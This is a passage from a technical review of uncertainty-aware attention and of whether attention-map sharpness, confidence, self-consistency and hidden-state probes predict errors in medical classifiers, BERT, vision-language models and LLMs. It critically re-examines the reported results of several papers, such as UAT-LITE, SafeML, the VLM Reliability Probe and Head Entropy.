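In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) deliberately trained networks to produce unstable attention. Their networks predict outcomes such as death or sepsis from medical records. For each measurement, the network computes a mean and a standard deviation, draws an attention score from the corresponding normal distribution, and converts the score into a weight. Two measurements with equally high weights can therefore differ in how noisy those weights are.

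An older form of random attention couldn't make this distinction because it switched attention to each input either on, with probability $\mu$, or off. The variance was therefore $\mu(1-\mu)$, so an input of medium importance, with $\mu = 0.5$, always had the highest possible variance.

For one intensive-care patient, the new network gave weight to mechanical ventilation and a drop in consciousness with very low variance. It also gave weight to a slow heart rate, but with high variance. Heo and colleagues consider this sensible, since a slow heart rate is worrying but not decisive.

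Across six prediction tasks, expected calibration error averaged 4.7 percentage points with ordinary attention, 3.8 with noise that was the same for every patient, and 3.1 with noise that depended on the patient. This is good evidence that the learned noise improved the predicted probabilities.

The evidence on abstention is less direct. Heo and colleagues ran each network 30 times per patient and had it output "I don't know" when its predictions varied too much. The networks with learned noise made fewer errors than the ordinary one at the same number of correct answers. But attention noise is only one source of the variation in predictions. Deferring patients based on the attention variance itself would have tested whether an unstable map signals a likely error.

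### UAT-LITE: repeated passes that alter attention

Researchers have since proposed several Bayesian versions of attention, but these typically need a modified architecture or special training. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, avoid both by working with a language model that someone has already trained. They use BERT, a transformer for classifying text, and proceed as follows:

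1. They leave dropout on and run the same text through the model ten times.
2. In each pass, they record every token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first attention layer.
3. For each token, they compute the standard deviation of every embedding component over the passes so far and average these into one number, $U_i$.
4. In the next pass, they use $U_i$ to shrink the token's attention scores in all layers. The first pass has no earlier passes to draw on, so it uses $U_i = 0$.
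5. They average the ten sets of class scores and make the prediction from the average.

With $d$ embedding components and a constant $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the effect, the formulas are

$$U_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathrm{SD}\big(z_{ik}\big), \qquad \tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda U_i}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score that determines how much token $i$ takes from token $j$.

Hossain and colleagues' default formula multiplies all of token $i$'s scores by the same factor, so an unstable token spreads its own attention more evenly. For scores of 2.83, 0, 0 and 0, a factor of 0.8 lowers the largest weight from 0.85 to 0.76. They describe this as giving less weight to unstable tokens, but other tokens can attend to an unstable token as much as before. They also tested a version in which the factor depends on token $j$, but it sharply reduced accuracy on one of the tasks.

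$U_i$ also probably does not measure uncertainty about the text. A BERT embedding at this stage depends on the token and its position (and, for paired texts, on which of the two it belongs to), but not on the surrounding words. An ambiguous "bank" and an unambiguous one in the same position would therefore have the same $U_i$, apart from random variation. In a small test with single examples, the system's confidence was 99% for the ambiguous "bank closed" but only 70% for "bank account", where the context makes the meaning clear.

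Chance may also account for a large part of $U_i$. When Hossain and colleagues multiplied all embeddings by a constant, the new ranking of tokens by $U_i$ correlated with the old one at only 0.10 to 0.23.

They tested the method on three main tasks: deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The expected calibration errors were as follows:

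| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Ordinary dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, ten passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| BERT with temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |

The abstract gives an average relative reduction of about 20% compared with BERT, but the average in these results falls by 10%. Only MNLI improves by about 20%, and SST-2 gets worse. UAT-LITE beat two other dropout settings on average but did worse on all three tasks than ordinary dropout with the same number of passes, so this comparison provides no evidence that altering the attention helped. Temperature scaling did far better and adds almost no computation, while UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as BERT. Hossain and colleagues accept that temperature scaling is the stronger method for calibration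 and recommend combining it with UAT-LITE.

The selective prediction results matter more for deferral. Hossain and colleagues tested selective prediction on four datasets that differ from the training data. HANS and ANLI contain sentence pairs designed to mislead models, SNLI contains more ordinary pairs, and IMDb contains long film reviews. The second and third columns show the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The last two show accuracy among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

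| Test set | Area, BERT | Area, UAT-LITE | Accuracy at 0.9, BERT | Accuracy at 0.9, UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.529 | 0.539 | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| ANLI | 0.713 | 0.713 | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| SNLI | 0.177 | 0.179 | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| IMDb | 0.064 | 0.069 | 89.3% | 88.6% |

UAT-LITE did not reduce the area on any of the four datasets. On SNLI, its confident answers were slightly more accurate, but there were fewer of them (20% of cases compared with 26%). On HANS and ANLI, the area for BERT was larger than its overall error rate (0.519 and 0.689), so deferring by confidence was slightly worse than deferring at random. UAT-LITE didn't fix this, although a warning signal would be most valuable on these datasets.

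The paper reports one clear gain on HANS. When the second sentence does not follow from the first, BERT's accuracy was 18% to 34%, depending on the type of trick, and UAT-LITE's was 27% to 56%. But overall accuracy stayed at 48%, so UAT-LITE must have lost about as much on the pairs where the second sentence does follow. It predicted "does not follow" more often without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

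### SafeML: comparing new heatmaps with earlier ones

SafeML is a method for detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. It compares the empirical cumulative distribution functions of the two datasets, which give the share of observations at or below each value. One simple measure of distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. For example, if 50% of training images and 80% of new images score 0.6 or lower on some measure, the gap at 0.6 is 0.3. The comparison requires a batch of new images, but deferral requires a decision about each image.

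In *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to single images. They compute a Grad-CAM map for every possible diagnosis and assign each pixel to the diagnosis whose map has the highest value there. Then they measure how much of the outlined lesion the resulting map covers and how much of the surrounding skin it includes. They determine the normal range of these two scores before deployment and treat a new image outside that range as doubtful. They don't report the limits of the range or any distances between distributions.

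Inside the normal range, a convolutional network (MobileNetV2) was right about 80% of the time, and a vision transformer was right about 70% of the time on one of the two datasets. Outside the range, accuracy was about 30%. Paxton and colleagues note that accuracy was also higher inside the range than among predictions with a probability above 50%. But 50% is a very lenient threshold for a choice between three diagnoses. A fair comparison would raise the threshold until both rules accepted the same number of images.

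The deferral system uses a second classifier to classify each diagnosis as correct or wrong from the two map scores and the predicted probabilities. Paxton and colleagues tested it on images with five levels of blur. At the lowest level, the second classifier identified 90% to 96% of the correct diagnoses and 68% to 89% of the wrong ones. At the highest level, it identified 84% to 95% of the correct diagnoses and 74% to 83% of the wrong ones.

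These rates would be useful in practice. On one dataset, the system recognised 91% of MobileNetV2's correct diagnoses and 80% of its wrong ones. If a quarter of 1,000 diagnoses were wrong, a system with those rates would defer about 268 images and leave 50 errors among the other 732, so the error rate would fall from 25% overall to 7% among the images it kept. These results may be optimistic, however, because the blurred images are versions of the original dataset, so the second classifier may have learned from sharper copies of the same lesions.

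Paxton and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even when confidence is high and the attention maps are consistent. In one of their examples, the map highlights the lesion, as a doctor would expect, but the diagnosis is wrong. They conclude that a map should not count as proof of a correct answer, which is why they use the statistical check.

The paper doesn't test the second classifier without the map scores, so the maps' contribution is unknown. One comparison suggests that it was small. For the vision transformer on the larger dataset, ISIC 2019, the two map scores had correlations of −0.12 and 0.03 with accuracy, but the deferral system worked at least as well for this combination as for any other at every level of blur. Its performance probably came mostly from the predicted probabilities.

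## Vision-language models: sharp attention and correct answers

When a vision-language model describes a photograph, it sometimes hallucinates things that are not there. Several teams try to detect these hallucinations using the attention from each generated word to the image. In one caption from *SAKED* (2026), attention for the word "bus" gathered on the bus, while attention for the hallucinated word "people" was diffuse and differed from head to head. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports the same pattern in the attention entropies of real and hallucinated words. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) proposes measuring entropy over whole objects instead of patches, and *HALMES* (2026) uses attention entropy as one of several features for detecting hallucinations.

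The idea behind such work is that a model's answer should be trustworthy if the model focuses tightly on the relevant part of the image. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this the attention-confidence assumption in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, and they tested it with a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues had reported the same study a month earlier in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, so the two preprints count as one piece of evidence.

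### Three models and two measures

The study covers LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B (the suffixes give approximate parameter counts in billions). Each has an image encoder that turns the picture into patch vectors and a language model that takes those vectors and the question as input. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 patches per image and has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

The main comparison uses 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 come from the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a photograph. When the object is absent, it is one that often appears alongside things in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. Another 90 are open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench. Mann and colleagues wrote the other 2,000 themselves, 1,000 about counting and 1,000 about spatial relations.

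Two measures describe the shape of the attention map. Spatial entropy is the entropy of the attention weights over the image patches. The cluster count is one less than the number of clusters formed by joining neighbouring patches among those with the top 30% of the attention, so a count of 0 means a single focus.

Before computing either measure, they average the weights over all heads in a layer and over all words of the answer.

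### The correlations

Across the 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for spatial entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the cluster count (−0.034 to 0.036). Both intervals include only very weak linear relationships. A correlation of −0.047 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.53 for detecting errors from entropy, if right and wrong answers were equally common and entropy were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

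The total of 3,090 equals one answer per question, so it is unclear how the answers of three models went into it. (In a conference abstract, Mann and colleagues give the number of samples as more than 50,000.)

A correlation could miss a more complicated relationship, so Mann and colleagues also trained a classifier on 11 features of the attention maps, with access to the correct labels. It predicted whether an answer was right with 52% to 55% accuracy. They call this near chance, which makes sense only if about half the answers in the sample were right. PaliGemma's overall accuracy was 78.6%, so a classifier that always predicted "right" would have scored 78.6% on a sample with that share of right answers.

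They then gave a small neural network the complete head-averaged maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA, or 18,432 numbers per answer. This attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.725, while a hidden-state probe reached 0.956 from a single layer.

Here are the results on the POPE questions:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or cluster count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output confidence | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
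| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

So the attention maps did contain some information about errors, but the two simple measures of shape didn't capture it. The maps may contain more than the attention probe detected, because the probe's first two layers alone have about 19 million adjustable weights, and an 80% training split of the POPE questions would provide only 800 examples to fit them.

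### Hiding the patches with the most attention

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. LLaVA's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points and PaliGemma's by 11.3, so the models did use what was in those patches.

This is compatible with a correlation of zero, because a model can depend on the patches it attends to even if its maps are equally sharp for right and wrong answers. The imagined X-ray classifier is an example, since it based every answer on a hospital's marker.

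Whether an answer is right also depends on what the model does with the content afterwards. To trace this, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state of an intermediate layer into scores for possible next words. At each layer, they subtracted the score of the strongest wrong word from the score of the correct one. Layers that process each vector separately, without attention, contributed 82% of the growth in this margin at its peak in LLaVA, 68% in Qwen2-VL and 48% in PaliGemma. In LLaVA, the attention map sharpened at layer 2 and then changed little for 28 layers, while the margin peaked only in the last layer. This explanation is less convincing for PaliGemma, because about half of the growth came from elsewhere.

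The masking result needs a control, because hiding any 30% of an image could lower accuracy. *AnswerMap* (2026) supplies one in a test centred on Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model. It took questions that the model had answered correctly, greyed out the one-eighth of the image that received the most attention in the best layer, and asked them again. On TextVQA, where the questions are about writing in photographs, 18.8% of the answers changed, compared with 8.2% after greying out random regions. On GQA, which has more general questions about scenes, only 3.0% changed, compared with 4.5% for random regions. The patches with the most attention may therefore matter when the answer is in one small place, but hardly matter when the model can find it elsewhere in the image.

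### The dog with the collar

One example in the study is a photograph of a dog on a surfboard. The dog is clearly wearing a red collar, but PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether it was wearing a collar. The model's attention map had one cluster and an entropy of 0.321, which put it among the most focused 15% of maps, so a rule that accepts answers with sharp maps would have accepted this wrong answer.

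Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that deeper layers in the major families of vision-language models often attended to the relevant evidence even when the answer was wrong.

It is less certain that the collar map shows close attention to the dog. The researchers call maps scattered when their entropy exceeds 4.5, so the entropy is evidently not normalised. If the unit is nats, a map with 90% of its weight on one patch and 10% on another would have an entropy of about 0.33. A dog on a surfboard would normally cover many more than two patches. Such extreme focus, even after averaging over heads, could come from an attention sink. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) gave a model an all-black image and found that fewer than 10% of the image tokens held more than half of the relevance, a score that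 traces influence through the layers.

PaliGemma's confidence in "No" was only 54.6%, barely above chance for a yes/no question, so ordinary confidence-based deferral would probably have caught this error.

In another example, the attention map was more informative than the model's confidence. The model counted four baseball players in a picture of three and gave "Four" a probability of 92%, although its attention formed three separate clusters. Comparing the number of clusters with the answer would have exposed the error. This check only works for counting, and it differs from a sharpness rule, which would have penalised the map for having more than one cluster.

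Mann and colleagues add that the map was sharp and on the right object in 15% of the wrong answers, and scattered in 22% of the right ones. The scattered maps with right answers often came from questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Neither percentage is enough to judge the signal. If 15% of right answers also had sharp, well-placed maps, sharpness would be useless, but if 60% did, it would be quite informative.

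### What averaging and pooling can hide

Averaging over heads can produce a spread-out map from heads that are each sharply focused. Take four patches and two heads:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Normalised entropy of each head | Normalised entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different targets | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
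| Divided attention | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

If the first row were typical of right answers and the second of wrong ones, the entropy of either head would separate right from wrong perfectly, but the entropy of the average would be the same for both. This loss of information can grow with the number of heads, and LLaVA has 32 in each layer.

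Averaging attention over the words of the answer has a similar effect. A model that describes a dog and then a surfboard should move its attention from one to the other, and the average will cover both.

The study partly checked whether the choice of heads matters by keeping only those that contributed most to the output. The researchers report that attention then explained at most 8% of the variance in correctness, and they treat this as another failure. The 8% is for PaliGemma. If it comes from a single measure, it means a correlation of 0.28. At PaliGemma's accuracy of 78.6%, and with normally distributed scores, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, well above the 0.55 for its output confidence on POPE. The 8% is probably too optimistic because it is the highest of several results, and the maximum for the other two models was below 1%. Still, the PaliGemma result is hardly evidence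 that the choice of heads makes no difference.

Pooling the tasks is another concern. In the following invented example, focused maps go with right answers in both tasks:

| | Focused maps | Diffuse maps |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 6 of 20 right (30%) |
| Whole scene | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 52 of 80 right (65%) |
| Both tasks | 58 of 100 right (58%) | 58 of 100 right (58%) |

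The pooled correlation is exactly zero because scene questions are easier and also tend to produce diffuse maps. Pooling could also mask a correlation within question types in the real data, particularly since the right number of clusters in a counting question depends on the number of objects.

Pooling can't explain the results on POPE, because all 1,000 questions belong to one task. The AUROC was 0.50 for each of the three models. If 300 of the answers were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.04 on either side, so a moderate effect in the head-averaged maps is unlikely. Effects that run in opposite directions for "yes" and "no" answers could still cancel out.

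### Keeping the heads apart

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, trained detectors that receive a separate value from every head. One version uses the distance of each head's attention from an even distribution, which over $N$ positions is $\ln N - H$ and so contains the same information as the entropy $H$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that version reached an AUROC of 0.955 on POPE, where Mann and colleagues had found 0.50 for the entropy of the averaged map.

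The two numbers measure different things. Wang and colleagues forced the model to produce both "Yes" and "No" for each question, then tested whether the detector could identify the wrong answer. The model would never have given most of these wrong answers on its own.

That makes the test much easier, as the model's own probabilities show. Let $p$ be the share of questions the model gets right and $A$ the AUROC of its confidence for real errors. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, and compare the probability of a correct word from one question with that of a wrong word from another:

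- If the model was right on both questions, the correct word always has the higher probability.
- If it was wrong on both, the correct word never does.
- If it was right on one and wrong on the other, the correct word wins whenever the model was more confident in its right answer than in its wrong one, which has probability $A$.

The AUROC in the forced test is therefore

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A.$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 86.4% of the questions correctly. Even if its confidence did not predict its errors ($A = 0.5$), the forced test would give 0.864.

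A better test of the detector is to reverse the answers it flags and measure the change in accuracy. Wang and colleagues did this with their best hallucination detector, which uses the share of attention that each head gives to the image, the question, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the text generated so far. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE rose from 86.4% to 89.3%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. On the adversarial questions, however, the net gain was close to zero for the four main models. The detector may still have found errors there, because reversing the flagged answers raises accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong. Deferral can be worthwhile even when a much smaller share are wrong.

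The results on captions are more impressive. The models wrote the captions, and the researchers marked each object mentioned as present in or absent from the photograph. For LLaVA, using one entropy-like value per attention head gave an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.486 for the word's probability. Part of the 0.904 may come from the identity of the words, since a model probably invents some objects more often than others, and attention can reveal which word it is producing. A detector given only the noun and its position in the caption would be a useful control.

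Averaging over heads lost information in these experiments. For LLaVA's captions, the AUROC from attention shares fell from 0.926 with separate heads to 0.827 with one average per layer. On POPE, it fell only from 0.971 to 0.950, so averaging alone can't account for the difference from Mann and colleagues' 0.50. The forced answers and the training on labelled examples must explain much of that difference.

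Wang and colleagues also found that no attention measure was related to hallucination in the same way across all heads and tasks. Within one model, the same measure could rise with hallucination in some heads and fall in others, and for attention to the image, the relation reversed between POPE and captions. This limits what a viewer can infer from a heatmap, even one from a single head. A detector can learn which heads should have focused attention and which should not, but it needs labelled examples from the same model and task.

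Mann and colleagues therefore showed that, for three small models from 2023 and 2024, the sharpness of a head-averaged attention map didn't help rank the answers to POPE questions. This evidence doesn't establish their stronger claim that reliability is largely detached from attention.

### Confidence, repeated answers and hidden states

On POPE, output confidence was almost as poor as attention. On two other benchmarks, it did far better for PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL:

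| | VQA v2, confidence | VQA v2, probe | TextVQA, confidence | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

Confidence, which needs no training, beat the hidden-state probe in three of the six comparisons. It scored 0.892, much better than the confidence scores in the medical benchmarks.

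On POPE, self-consistency, or agreement among repeated answers, was the best signal that needed no labels. Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, and the share that agreed correlated with correctness at 0.43. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 92.8%). They don't report how often all ten agreed, but the interval's width is consistent with about 660 questions, which would be 66% of POPE but only 21% of the pooled set.

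The large gap between self-consistency and confidence on POPE is odd. If a model answers with a single word, the share of "yes" among its samples is an estimate of the probability it assigns to "yes". Self-consistency with ten samples should therefore rank the answers about as well as confidence does, or slightly worse because ten samples give only a rough estimate. Yet for LLaVA, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.78 and confidence had 0.54. One possible reason is that the models answered in full sentences and the confidence score included words after "yes" or "no", which carry little information about the object.

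Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that the 0.54 understates how useful LLaVA's confidence is as a signal. In their forced test, the model's probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.933. Solving the formula above for $A$ gives 0.79, almost the same as self-consistency. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.933 covers all three parts of POPE and the adversarial part is the hardest. The same calculation gives only 0.54 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so confidence may really be a weak signal for some models.

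The probe results also need checking. The June preprint reports the same scores for the three models on POPE and LLaVA-Bench: 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971. A 20% test split of LLaVA-Bench contains only 18 questions, so a match to three decimals for all three models is almost certainly a copying error. A linear probe on LLaVA's last hidden state reached only 0.620, so the 0.956 depends on a different layer or a more flexible probe.

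A hidden-state probe can also pick up which answer the model gave. For example, a model might be asked 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, where the correct answer is "yes" for half. If it says "yes" to all 500 of those and, wrongly, to 200 of the rest, all its errors are "yes" answers. A detector that flags every "yes" then has an AUROC of 0.69 without any information about the image. Wang and colleagues check for this by testing their attention detector on "yes" and "no" answers separately, and the probes in the other study need the same check.

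Each of these signals has a practical drawback. Self-consistency takes ten times the computation of a single answer. *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models* tries to avoid repeated runs by predicting from one pass whether a model will answer consistently when inputs are reworded or restyled. Like attention maps and hidden-state probes, this method requires access to the model's internals. Users who can only use a model through an online service usually have to rely on repeated sampling, or on output probabilities if the provider supplies them.

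## Language models: predicting errors from individual attention heads

Head-averaged attention maps failed to predict errors on POPE, but four recent methods for text-only language models analyze attention heads individually. Head Entropy, UHead and a method based on divergence from uniform attention learn from labelled answers which heads matter. RAUQ selects heads by a fixed rule and combines their attention weights with the model's probabilities.

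### Head Entropy

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measure the spread of each head's attention with the 2-Rényi entropy:

$$H_2 = -\ln \sum_{j} a_j^2$$

Like Shannon entropy, 2-Rényi entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one position and $\ln n$ when the weight is spread evenly over $n$ positions. But it squares the weights, so small weights count for less. For example, the weights 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have a Shannon entropy of 0.59 nats and a 2-Rényi entropy of 0.31 nats.

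Shannon entropy and 2-Rényi entropy usually rank attention maps in a similar order, but not always. For example, a map with 80% of its weight on one token and 1% on each of twenty others has a higher Shannon entropy than an even split between two tokens (1.10 against 0.69), but a lower 2-Rényi entropy (0.44 against 0.69).

The method has three steps:

1. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, compute $H_2$ for every token in every head.
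2. For each head $k$, average the values over the tokens of one part of the text, such as the question or the answer. This gives one number per head, $\bar{H}_k$.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k \beta_k \bar{H}_k\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the regression has 1,024 coefficients $\beta_k$. Fitting penalizes their absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and removes most of the heads that add little to the prediction.

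Ostmeier and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge, with no supporting text), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several supplied passages) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They sampled 50,000 training questions from each set and marked an answer correct if it matched the reference.

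The closest competitor was Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures where attention goes rather than how widely it spreads. For each head, it takes the average weight that a new token gives to a token of the prompt, $A_{\text{prompt}}$, and the average weight it gives to a token of the answer so far, $A_{\text{answer}}$. The feature is

$$\frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{answer}}}$$

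If 100 prompt tokens share 60% of the attention weight and ten answer tokens share the other 40%, the averages are 0.006 and 0.04, and the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.04) = 0.13. The idea is that a model is more likely to make things up when it relies more on its own output than on the prompt. As in Head Entropy, a logistic regression combines the ratios from all heads.

These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last two columns, the detector learned from one set of questions and was tested on the other two:

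| Model | Same set, Head Entropy | Same set, Lookback Lens | Other sets, Head Entropy | Other sets, Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The two methods perform almost equally well on familiar questions, so location and spread seem to carry about the same amount of information. Head Entropy has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, although the advantage is only 0.01 for the largest model.

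Ostmeier and colleagues don't report selective risk, but a rough calculation shows how the lower AUROC on unfamiliar questions would affect deferral. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, which is about right for Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. Deferring the more doubtful half of the answers would then leave an error rate among the rest of 23% at an AUROC of 0.85, but 37% at 0.68.

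### How much better than token probability?

Head Entropy needs many labelled answers. Its performance levelled off at about 10,000, far more than most hospitals could have experts label. Untrained scores did much worse overall. Ostmeier and colleagues found that Head Entropy beat the best of them by 0.07 to 0.21.

On medical questions, the lead could be smaller. For Llama-3.2-3B on MedMCQA, the results were as follows:

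| Score | Trained on labels? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Head Entropy | Yes | 0.72 |
| Average token probability | No | 0.68 |
| Average token entropy | No | 0.67 |
| Regression on the final hidden state | Yes | 0.56 |
| Confidence the model states in words | No | 0.54 |
| Attention score from LLM-Check | No | 0.52 |

(The paper's corresponding table for Llama-3.1-8B repeats every number but one, so it is probably a copying error.)

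The gain over token probability here is 0.04. In the test on unfamiliar questions, the only comparison is with Lookback Lens, which also loses accuracy when the questions change. Token probability isn't trained, so a mismatch between training and test questions can't affect it. For Llama-3.2-3B, token probability scores 0.68 on medical questions, the same as Head Entropy's average on unfamiliar sets.

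Results for the Qwen3 models on medical questions are much better, but they may be inflated. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. But Qwen3-8B answered only 39% of these questions correctly, fewer than either Llama model, although it beat both on the other two datasets. The prompt told the model to repeat the text of the correct option, and the scoring required an exact match. If Qwen3-8B often chose the right option but worded it differently, or stopped before it reached an answer, the detector could score well by recognising badly formatted or unfinished answers, which would be much easier than recognising medical errors.

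### Predicting errors from the question alone

Head Entropy can also predict errors before the model starts its answer. Using only attention from the question tokens, it averaged an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for a regression on hidden states. A system could use this prediction to send a difficult question to a stronger model or a person without first generating an answer.

The hidden-state baseline was probably weak, because it used only the final layer, which also gave poor results in Mann and colleagues' study of vision-language models.

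A score computed from the question alone can only measure difficulty, so a classifier given only the wording, like Khanmohammadi and colleagues', would be a good control. Question length should be another, since the entropies are not normalised. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the highest possible average entropy is 2.36 nats for a 26-token question and 3.01 nats for a 52-token question.

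According to Ostmeier and colleagues, the signal in the question seems to grow with model size. For Qwen3, the AUROC rises from 0.72 to 0.76 to 0.81 as the models get larger. However, the paper gives no accuracy for the largest Qwen3 model on HotpotQA, and its averages by model and by dataset agree only if that combination is missing. HotpotQA was by far the hardest dataset for this test, with an average AUROC of 0.60. Without it, the average for Qwen3-8B would rise from 0.76 to roughly 0.84, above the largest model's 0.81.

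### Does training suppress diffuse attention?

Ostmeier and colleagues motivate the method with an argument about training. Some attention patterns change a lot when their underlying scores change slightly, so training updates are likely to disrupt them. The patterns that remain after training should be less sensitive. If diffuse patterns are the sensitive ones, a diffuse pattern in a new answer may indicate that the model has not learned the material well.

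The sensitivity of softmax is described by its Jacobian, a table of how much each weight changes when each score changes:

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top$$

The paper states that the size of this matrix rises with the 2-Rényi entropy. Its appendix goes further, claiming that the Schatten-2 norm "is exactly the 2-Rényi entropy". The Schatten-2 norm, also called the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Working it out gives

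$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 - 2\sum_i a_i^3 + \Big(\sum_i a_i^2\Big)^2$$

For even attention over $n$ positions, this equals $(n-1)/n^2$. The entropy $\ln n$ keeps growing with $n$, but the norm peaks at $n = 2$ and then shrinks towards zero:

| Attention | 2-Rényi entropy | Squared Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even over 2 positions | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
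| Even over 100 positions | 4.61 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The claim is true if there are only two positions, or if the trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) replaces the Frobenius norm. The trace adds up the sensitivity over all independent ways of changing the scores. For any number of positions, it equals $1 - \sum_i a_i^2$, or $1 - e^{-H_2}$, which rises with the entropy. With two positions, the Frobenius norm equals the same expression. With three or more, the norm can fall as the entropy rises. For example, attention spread evenly over three positions has a higher entropy than attention spread evenly over two, but a lower norm.

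The spectral norm measures sensitivity to the most disruptive change. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) proved that it can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when two positions share the weight equally. It is close to zero when attention falls on one position or spreads evenly over many. They conclude that the training signal through softmax fades at both extremes, which would make very diffuse heads hard to change too.

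Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures sensitivity in a third way and gets a different result. This measure is the maximum total weight that can move if every score may change by a small fixed amount. It depends on how evenly the weights can be divided into two groups. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are exactly as sensitive as four equal weights, because both sets can be divided into two groups that each sum to 0.5.

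Emadi also measured attention entropy and sensitivity in three training runs of a model with 774 million parameters. Attention became more focused, with normalised entropy falling from 0.987 to 0.726, but sensitivity stayed near its maximum for at least half of the sampled rows in every layer examined.

Ostmeier and colleagues also found that average entropy fell as a small model, OLMo2-1B, was trained, but this doesn't show that high entropy marks a wrong answer. In their regression, high entropy counts towards correctness in some heads and against it in others, and they acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why. They present the argument as motivation rather than proof, and the detector doesn't depend on it, because each head's sign comes from the labelled answers.

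### Divergence from even attention

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses almost the same detector with a different measure of spread. For each head, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights and an even distribution over the same $n$ positions. Since the weights sum to 1, the formula simplifies:

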